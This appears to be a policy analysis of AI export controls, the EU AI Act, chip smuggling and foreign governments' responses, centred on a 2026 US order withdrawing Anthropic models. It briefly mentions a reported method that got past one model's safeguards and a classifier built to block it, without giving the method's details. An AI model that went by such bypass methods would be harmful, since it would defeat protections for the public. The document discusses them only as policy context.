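Fable 5 returned to foreign users with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. Anthropic says it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Users in countries such as Kenya thus had to accept a trade-off between safety and usefulness that an American company had worked out with the American government.

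Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and said it would report significant weaknesses quickly. It offered staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale to rate the severity of gaps in a model's safeguards. The rating depends on how much capability a gap adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easily others could discover the method. Such a scale could have given both sides a common basis for arguing about Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic hoped it might eventually contribute to global coordination, but foreign governments had no stated role in writing it.

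Ending the licence requirement did not restore foreign access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to partners abroad. The EU had been offered access in early June and lost it within days. On 10 September, 72 days after the controls ended, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Techzine reported that neither ENISA nor the British institute had the newer Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was again setting the main conditions for access. It offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations that passed its own verification programmes and, by default, agreed to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

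### A safety standard or a nationality rule

Lutnick never stated how much risk he would tolerate, so outsiders have to infer it from what he refused and what he accepted. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide which models to restrict. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, the government restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools already offer it. The second approach covers far more models, but it is easier to administer because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. It is also easier to defend when the harm would be irreversible, since a government that waits for proof may act too late.

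Anthropic's defence was an incremental-risk argument. The official's remark about Mythos's level of capability fits neither approach neatly. It sets a capability threshold, but at the level of the most capable model then available, where a model is most likely to add something new.

The government evidently accepted some risk, because on 30 June it let Fable 5 return although Anthropic had said openly that it expected people to find more gaps. A figure of 99% does not show how much risk remained. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who tried that often. The danger depends more on these two points than on the percentage.

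The new classifier closed a gap that Anthropic had always considered minor, so it probably doesn't fully explain why a model that was unacceptable on 12 June was acceptable on 30 June. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Officials may have become more willing to accept the risk because they would see the next model earlier and have more influence over it. If so, they settled for a procedure, much as the EU does in its Code of Practice, but only the US government had a role in it.

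The order was worded as a nationality rule. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans on 13 June, the order would have allowed an American planning a cyberattack to use it, but not a French hospital checking its own software. A pure safety standard would have treated dangerous users the same way regardless of nationality. In practice, the order worked as a safety recall because everyone lost access to the model. Export law gives the Commerce Department power over transfers to foreigners, so officials who wanted a general recall probably had to write it as a ban on foreign use.

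The partial release suggests that an organisation's nationality still mattered in its own right. Clearing the less guarded model first made some sense, since safeguards matter less when every user has been vetted. But every approved organisation was American. A Japanese citizen working for an approved bank in New York could use Mythos 5, while one working for a bank in Tokyo could not, however good the bank's security. The order is best understood as combining a safety judgement about the models with a presumption that American institutions were more trustworthy than foreign ones.

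It is unclear whether the order made people in excluded states safer. For 18 days nobody could misuse Fable 5 against them, but their own security teams could not use it either. Chatham House argues that denying foreign safety institutes and allies access to such models weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

### What one case can prove

The order showed that one government could end worldwide access to a commercial product within hours, by private letter and without interagency review. A British government institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but officials in Washington decided to withdraw the model.

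The case can't show how often this power would work. Anthropic is an American company, it kept the models on servers it controlled, and it complied the same evening. The US government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and it would have had much less leverage over a Chinese developer. The order also ended too soon to show whether foreign customers would have moved permanently to other suppliers.

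The threat of another order may matter more than the order itself. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Kessler warned in his testimony that BIS has "tools" to restrict a model's spread when its developer doesn't provide this access. If companies respond by delaying or changing models in private, people abroad will see no recall, and researchers will find the government's influence much harder to detect.

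The government's motive is also uncertain. Officials could have written the same letter out of a real fear of cyberattacks, a suspicion about China or a grudge against Anthropic. A better test would be how they treat an equally capable model with a similar weakness from a company they have no quarrel with. Even that would not show how much danger the June order averted, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with Fable 5 if it had stayed available.

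## Measurements of how far companies and buyers follow the rules

Anthropic obeyed the June order the same evening, and anyone could see that it had. It is much harder to measure how thousands of companies respond to the AI Act or how many chips get past the American controls, because companies rarely publish what a rule made them change and smugglers hide their shipments. Researchers therefore count what they can observe, such as what companies write about their policies, when they release a model in each market, and which shipments lead to an indictment.

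### Companies that cite the AI Act

The largest survey, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies. Most are large, and more of them come from industries where AI could do workers the most harm. The researchers had a language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages and fill in a questionnaire wherever the text gave explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the answers.

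Only 13% of the companies said they follow a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those named the AI Act. That is about 205 companies, or 7% of the sample. (One page of the report gives 28.7% instead of 13%, but 13% fits the report's figures for individual sectors and 28.7% does not.) The next most common frameworks were a voluntary American one, cited by 12% of the companies with a framework, and a set of international technical standards, cited by 10%.

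The Foundation later found that 47% of the citing companies (about 96) have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Of these, 35% (about 34) are in the United States, more than in any other country.

The "nearly half" figure is weak evidence of wide influence, because most of the companies in the sample are from outside the EU. At most 676 are from the EU, which is the number from all of Europe except the UK. So at least 16% of the EU companies cited the Act, compared with at most about 4% of the others. Interest outside the EU is concentrated in a few industries. One in five American IT companies in the sample cited the Act, the highest rate of any American sector.

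Companies headquartered outside the EU can still be legally obliged to follow the EU AI Act, although Hajdari's article describes the non-EU companies that cite it as having no such obligation. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that American companies are the EU's main suppliers of AI models and systems, which brings them under the Act. The American IT companies that cite the Act most often are probably also among the most likely to sell AI in Europe.

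The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, therefore distinguishes the reach of EU law over foreign companies from companies' voluntary adoption of EU standards. The 96 companies probably include both companies bound by EU law and voluntary adopters. The survey doesn't record what these companies do for customers outside the EU, where the Act doesn't usually apply, so researchers can't use it to measure the Brussels effect.

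A company can also cite the Act in a policy document without changing any of its AI systems to comply. Across the whole sample, 12.4% of companies reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems, and only 2.7% reported keeping a formal register of their AI models. The companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than the EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. But large companies tend to disclose more about how they govern AI, so the difference may partly reflect size. The survey can also understate compliance, because a company that complies without writing about it looks the same as one that does nothing.

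Company warnings to investors are also weak evidence of compliance. By March 2025, more than 70 American listed companies had named the Act as a business risk in their annual reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* (2025). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so they have reason to include even unlikely ones. The filings show that lawyers were paying attention to the Act before most of its rules applied, but they don't show that any company had changed a product.

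Outsiders can check directly whether developers have published the training-data summaries that the Act requires. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* suggests that developers had published about two-thirds of the required summaries. The count depends on which releases the researchers treat as separate models. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and several others had recently released models.

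A summary of training data is much cheaper to produce than a serious test for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that hasn't published a summary may well be behind on its harder duties too. The summaries mainly help copyright holders and privacy regulators, though, and a developer could publish a perfect one for a model that helps people make weapons.

### Products that differ by market

The best evidence that companies sometimes treat markets differently, instead of applying the strictest rule everywhere, is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

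The researchers used public sources to judge the main reason in each of 68 cases, and tentatively concluded that it was regulation in 56. Most of these involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video met more obstacles than text-only models. British and EU data protection laws are broadly similar, so their wording can't easily explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on what the law required.

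GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This is only weak evidence that the Act won't delay models in future, because its rules for general-purpose models applied for just ten months of the study period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) that policymakers should consider rollout delays when they design and apply AI rules.

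One of the delayed models was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable by one index. It reached European users of the web app 71 days late, but developers in Europe could build products on it from the first day. The delay for a single model can therefore depend on how customers access it.

The study records when a model arrived but not which features it had, so a model that launched everywhere on the same day with a feature switched off for Europeans would count as not delayed. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that American companies responded to earlier EU laws on digital services by redesigning only the European versions of their products. It doesn't count these redesigns, and nobody seems to have counted them for AI.

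There is also some evidence of companies making one change for all markets. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's announcement that future Claude models will mark the text they generate with a hidden pattern to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic described this watermark as a feature of the models, not of a European edition. If it keeps to that, the EU law will also let a reader in Nairobi check whether Claude wrote a text. The watermark makes deception easier to detect but does little to reduce risks from weapons or cyberattacks.

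The delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example.

### Safety testing before and after the EU rules

For catastrophic risk, the most useful study would compare how the leading developers tested and guarded their models before and after August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. No such study appears to exist, and its results would be hard to interpret because the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and the companies' promises at Seoul both came before the AI Act entered into force.

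American states then made their own rules. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties began. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO describe California's laws as requiring companies above certain thresholds to report risk assessments and safety measures for large models. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. An American developer that published a risk report in 2026 may have been complying with California's law, following the EU's Code of Practice, preparing for New York's law, or continuing its earlier practice.

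People in excluded states get the same protection from the report whichever law produced it. But they would need to know which law was responsible to predict what happens if one of the laws changes. If it was California's, an EU decision to relax the AI Act would reduce their protection very little.

Researchers could separate the causes by looking at duties that only one of the laws contains. Signatories of the EU's Code promise free access for outside evaluators. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but not to use any. If the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter gave evaluators more access after August 2025, and Meta, which refused to sign, did not, the Code would be the most likely explanation. The evidence would still be modest, because there are so few companies and they differ in other ways.

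### Estimates of diversion

Researchers use known cases of chip diversion to estimate how many cases went undetected. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its median estimate was that these chips provided 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

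Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and arrives at 660,000 H100 equivalents, converting different chips by how many 8-bit operations they perform per second. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The final figure is a weighted blend of two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. On the export side, the researchers added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. They subtracted some for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the estimated number of dealers by how much a dealer might sell and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave 700,000.

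The two results are reassuringly close, but they are not fully independent. Some of the same chips appear in the evidence for both, and the model of the Chinese market follows the one CNAS built. A third estimate, 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also builds on the CNAS figure.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, if 150,000 of the chips in known cases reached China, and authorities and journalists detect 80% of all diversion, the true total would be about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25%, it would be 600,000, and at 10%, 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers this whole range of detection rates plausible.

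Nearly nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases come from two sets of allegations, one against employees of the American server maker Supermicro and one about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The true total could be considerably different if a few large schemes were smaller than alleged or a few others remain undiscovered.

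Documents confirm individual cases, but on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The group considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the records.

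Customs statistics suggest smuggling on a larger scale. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as two countries classifying the same goods differently. Still, the figures give some support to the American licence requirement for Malaysia.

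Epoch AI estimates that diversion tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents. It attributes part of the increase to stricter American rules, which cut off chips that Chinese companies had been buying legally. More diversion therefore doesn't prove that a control failed, because a rule that stopped a million legal sales and caused 300,000 illegal ones would still leave buyers with far fewer chips.

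Diverted chips weaken the rule-making state's hold because they arrive without any conditions requiring their owners to screen customers or report to anyone. But according to Epoch AI, diverted servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if a local chip were nearly as good, so the premium is also a sign of how much they still depend on American technology.

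### Chips rented abroad

Diversion estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. These arrangements were lawful at the time.

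The American rule of November 2026 now covers deals like Tencent's. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, the deal's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, 45 times the amount above which a data centre needs a licence to serve a Chinese company. If the Japanese company was already providing that much when the rule took effect, it has until February 2027 to obtain a licence.

A May 2026 article, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese customers rent about 670,000 H100 equivalents, out of roughly 9 million commercially available. ChinaTalk's estimate is closer to a million. Cloud companies don't disclose their customers, so both estimates depend on assumptions about Chinese customers' share of the market. ChinaTalk argues that even the US government can't know how Chinese companies use this computing power unless cloud providers are required to identify their customers.

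The table lists the estimates together. Its figure for the amount bought legally or made in China is calculated from Epoch AI's statement that 300,000 is roughly a quarter of that amount.

| How Chinese companies got the computing power | H100 equivalents, around the end of 2025 | American hold over its use |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | About 1.2 million | Some over imported chips, little over Chinese ones |
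| Diverted | About 660,000 | None once the chips arrive |
| Rented abroad | About 670,000 | Strong, since the data centre can end access |

The total is about 2.5 million, of which more than half was diverted or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* supports this total with two similar estimates. One of its analysts counted the supply and got about 2.7 million. Another, who had not seen that result, estimated how much computing power Chinese AI companies need and got about 2.8 million. The second analyst called his method less precise and said both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

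Renting chips and smuggling them both get round the import controls, but the US keeps its leverage only when chips are rented. If the US government had stopped all renting earlier, Chinese companies would have had more reason to smuggle chips or buy local ones. BIS used some of this leverage when it restricted renting in November, and there are no data yet on whether the affected customers will apply for licences, rent less or find other suppliers.

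### Chinese chips

The most likely substitutes for American chips come from Huawei, China's main supplier. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, reports that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trails the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

China also makes far fewer AI chips. The think tank cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The figure for the United States is 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would provide about 1% to 2% as much computing power.

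SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Huawei. SemiAnalysis calculated that if the Chinese manufacturer SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But a die is only the bare processor, and a finished AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, which China has so far struggled to make in large numbers. The two views are compatible if memory limits production. If so, Huawei's output could rise quickly once Chinese memory makers catch up, and that would reduce American leverage.

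How far China lags also depends on American decisions. The Institute for Progress, the source of the production estimates above, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Approving one of Nvidia's more powerful export models would greatly shrink that advantage. So the US government can delay China's search for substitutes by selling it more chips, but it would give up some of the computing advantage that the controls are meant to protect.

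These estimates mainly concern China. For at least the next year or two, most buyers elsewhere have no large-scale alternative to American chips. A data centre operator in Malaysia or Brazil that didn't want to accept the American licence conditions would have to compete with Chinese companies for the same limited supply of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

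### Chinese open-weight models

Models are easier to replace than chips. The strongest open-weight models now come from China. The AI Accountability Lab cites reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is comparable to the larger American models.

If the gap of 3 to 12 months estimated in the Singapore Consensus applies to Fable 5's skills in cyberattack and defence, an open-weight model with similar skills should appear between September 2026 and June 2027. An order that withdraws the closed model gives defenders at most that much time, because it can't protect them from anyone who can run the open model.

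The open models also weaken the EU's influence, since people elsewhere can download files that the AI Office has restricted in Europe. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, says developers of open models may gradually release them more responsibly, partly to keep their access to the European market. The main Chinese developers' record on the Code and on training-data summaries gives little support for this so far.

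Chip controls still matter for open models because training them requires chips. If Alibaba trains a model on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and then publishes the weights, the American rule about who may rent those chips affects what people in every country can download. Tighter controls might delay Chinese open models or make them less capable. But no study has separated the effect of the controls from other factors that affect the gap between Chinese and American models, such as better training methods and training on American models' answers.

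A user needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it. A hospital in Kenya or a criminal could run a capable open-weight model on a single server. Chip controls therefore affect who develops the most capable models much more than who uses them.

### Whether the rules have made a third country safer

No dataset yet measures whether the American or European rules have lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe in a third country. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compare how often they occur with and without the rules. Even a large reduction in risk would take a long time to detect. If a rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the rule had worked.

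Researchers could measure some of the steps between the rules and the risk. They could send the same dangerous requests to a model from accounts in Brussels, Nairobi and Jakarta, in several languages, and record whether its safeguards differ. They could ask developers how often a test required by the EU made them delay or change a model, and whether the change applied worldwide. For chips, they could follow companies that were refused a licence and count how many dropped their projects, moved to a rented or Chinese chip, or switched to an open-weight model. The answers would show whether the rules raise or lower the risk, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from them would still require the kind of modelling that Koessler and colleagues consider highly unreliable.

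## How affected governments have responded

Foreign governments have said a good deal about the American and European rules, mostly about access to chips, their own reputations and who gets to decide. They have said very little about how much AI risk the rules leave them with.

### Singapore and the November 2026 rule

Singapore is one of the five countries that now need licences for advanced AI chips. When the rule was announced on 16 November, a government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The rule came days after allegations that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

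The government also asked for talks. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said she had spoken to the US deputy secretary of state about how the rule would work and how to "facilitate trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). The next day she met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore, as had happened in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

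A week later in Canberra, Singapore's prime minister described the limits of this help, saying "We do not enforce America's export controls" but that Singapore was working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026), in The Straits Times, adds that Singapore's own investigation concerns breaches of Singaporean law. The arrangement preserves the principle that one state does not apply another's controls, but it also gives Washington much of what it wants, because American officials get to see who is using the chips.

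Singapore's clearest complaint was that the United States had not shared all the information Singapore requested for the Megaspeed investigation. "Not all of it was forthcoming," the prime minister said when asked whether the United States had helped enough. Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up. If American agencies know more and don't share it, Singapore cannot easily fix the problem that led BIS to put it on the list.

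The rule may also cost Singapore less than one would expect from its share of Nvidia's revenue. In the 2025 statistics that Tham cites, Nvidia attributed 22% of its worldwide chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there. Most go straight from the factory to another country. The prime minister thought the effect on this trade was manageable, and was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres need.

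Singapore's prime minister was much blunter about tariffs than about chip controls. On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 20% on Singaporean goods, or 10% if Singapore signed a new trade agreement. The prime minister called the American claims behind the proposal "misguided and wrong", and said Singapore would not give up its power to set its own trade policy in exchange for a lower rate (Subhani, 2026, *US claims of Singapore’s excess capacity are ‘misguided and wrong’*). So his mild words about chips do not come from a general reluctance to criticise Washington. Singapore says its tariff should be zero under its free trade agreement, but it has no comparable promise about chips. It also has reason to want the chip controls to work, because its reputation suffers when smugglers use its companies.

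### Malaysia's conditions

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that his government had concerns about the American restrictions but would accept conditions on American companies. He said he had told President Trump this in Manila. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not expect a problem "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He gave a $15 billion Google project as an example of what was at stake.

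His account of the conditions does not match the November rule, which mainly concerns chips going into Malaysia. He said that chips American companies make there could be exported only to the United States, but the rule contains no such requirement.

He may have been describing a separate demand from trade negotiations, since he referred to "existing agreements" and said this was where talks with the Americans stood. Or he may have confused the two subjects while answering a question in parliament. Either way, his speech is poor evidence that Malaysia has accepted the actual licence conditions.

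Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would not agree to any condition that kept companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. America's November rule does not ban such investment, so he could keep this promise while the rule operated in full. The rule requires a licence before a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia can receive advanced American chips, and he did not say whether he objected to that.

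Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. On 13 November 2026, three days before BIS announced its rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether chips had left the country lawfully. These measures support the American controls through Malaysian law, which Malaysia can change.

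### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her government was "prepared" for the rule. She said Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China, and would examine companies more closely, "especially data centers".

Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect operations and investment. Earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks without the expected chips, according to Ang. The raid helped enforcement, but it took place before Indonesia was on the list, so it doesn't show what the government thinks of being listed.

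Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). Brazilian commentators have been more direct. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that BIS named no Brazilian company involved in diversion. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the real reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre.

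The Brazilian government is itself a potential buyer of advanced chips. Its science ministry plans to spend about 1 billion reais on an AI supercomputer that could need thousands of them. Depending on the chips it selects, the government might still have to wait for an American licence after securing the money and choosing a supplier. Queiroz sees a contradiction in a policy of technological sovereignty that relies on hardware another government can withhold.

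The economist Igor Lucena suspects that the listing reflects American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and its government's criticism of Washington. He told Gazeta do Povo that it might be one of the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil (Galão, 2026, *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*). This is one economist's view, and a licence requirement is not an embargo. But because BIS has not explained the listing, Brazil cannot easily rule out a political motive.

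### Allies in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule drew a sharper response in January 2025 because it openly ranked America's allies. It put ten EU countries in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, in the middle tier, which limited how many chips they could buy. The rule would have treated companies differently within a single market that is supposed to have no internal trade barriers.

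On the day of the announcement, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern in a joint statement, calling the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They were arguing that the United States had put some friendly countries in the wrong group. They did not dispute that it could sort countries into groups, or argue that the rule tolerated too much AI risk. Poland's government also protested.

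When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". This is unusual evidence that US officials took foreign objections into account. Those objections were probably not decisive, since BIS also said the rule would have stifled American innovation, and the chip industry had lobbied hard against the rule.

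In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU then said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States promised to try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place. The statement was political and did not bind either side, but within seven months the EU had moved from objecting to an American access rule to offering to adopt similar security requirements itself.

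The United Arab Emirates, another middle-tier country, also bargained. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42, the UAE's leading AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A Saudi company, Humain, received a similar authorisation. Both governments had promised large investments in the United States. Poorer countries cannot make such offers, so bargaining over chips is likely to favour rich states.

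### After the June 2026 order

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected people who had never bought an American chip. Canadian commentators took the order as proof that middle powers (countries with some influence but no dominant position) need guaranteed access to foreign models. Rieger quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, calling the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez had a commercial reason to say this.

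At Davos that January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged middle powers to act together. He said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). The EU responded to the withdrawal mainly by continuing to negotiate access for its cybersecurity agency, which finally received it in September.

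Many governments were already funding alternatives before the June order. In December 2024, Canada announced a C$2 billion plan for domestic computing power. In February 2025, the European Commission said it wanted to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national AI models. The June order may have strengthened support for such programmes, but it cannot have caused those that began a year or more earlier.

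These programmes also offer different kinds of protection. A model that a Korean company owns and runs in Korea would have kept working on 12 June. A data centre in Canada lets Canadian developers continue working if an American cloud company closes their accounts. Neither removes the need for chips, and Korea's plans include more than 260,000 from Nvidia. For now, most of these programmes reduce dependence on American models and cloud services by buying more American hardware.

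### China's position

China has objected to technology controls in general terms for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It also calls for developing countries to have a greater voice in AI governance.

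The Initiative supports testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and discussing at the UN an international institution to govern AI. China's stated complaint is therefore about being excluded from the technology and from decision-making, not about safety rules as such. This complaint suits China as the main target of the controls, but governments with different interests can also make it.

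China has gone further. In December 2024, a day after the United States extended its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and other electronics. It has also promoted substitutes for foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

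In October 2025, China announced a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. Some goods made outside China would have needed a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals essential for many magnets and electronic parts. Officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. China suspended the rule a month later as part of a trade truce. The episode weakens China's claim to oppose unilateral controls on principle, because it was ready to impose one on third countries when it controlled a key supply. Tham links to a Straits Times report that China also warned of retaliation over the November 2026 chip rule.

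### Developing countries at the United Nations

Developing countries, which have less power to retaliate, have made a similar complaint. In September 2023, the Group of 77, a UN negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries, met in Havana with China. Their declaration rejected "technological monopolies" that hinder developing countries. It also said states dominant in information technology should not use their position to contain others' legitimate development.

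In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. The resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment but did not oblige anyone to sell chips. Its adoption is weak evidence of what each government thinks, since a state can let a text pass without a vote even if it doesn't support every line.

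In July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told other leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. BIS put Brazil on its list 16 months later, so his government objected to concentrated control before it lost access itself.

In their statements, developing countries usually ask for a share of AI's benefits and a seat in the talks. They seldom propose a stricter or looser limit on catastrophic risk, but that doesn't mean they are content with the present level. A government without its own experts or access to the best models may be unable to work out what limit it would prefer.

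### The United States as an objector

The United States shares other governments' complaint about foreign overreach, but directs it at Europe. A presidential memorandum of February 2025, whose title refers to "overseas extortion", accused foreign governments of exerting "extraterritorial authority" over American technology companies. At the AI summit in Paris that month, Vice President JD Vance said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

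Vance also objected to the content of AI rules, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to argue against the draft Code of Practice. The United States is one of the few governments to have challenged the strictness of another government's AI safety rules, as well as that government's right to apply them.

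The Trump administration has also threatened retaliation. In August 2025, President Trump said that countries with digital taxes or regulations that discriminated against American companies would face extra tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. A country could then lose access to those chips because of how it regulated its own market. The European Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity in its territory. In December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, and four other people. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor American views.

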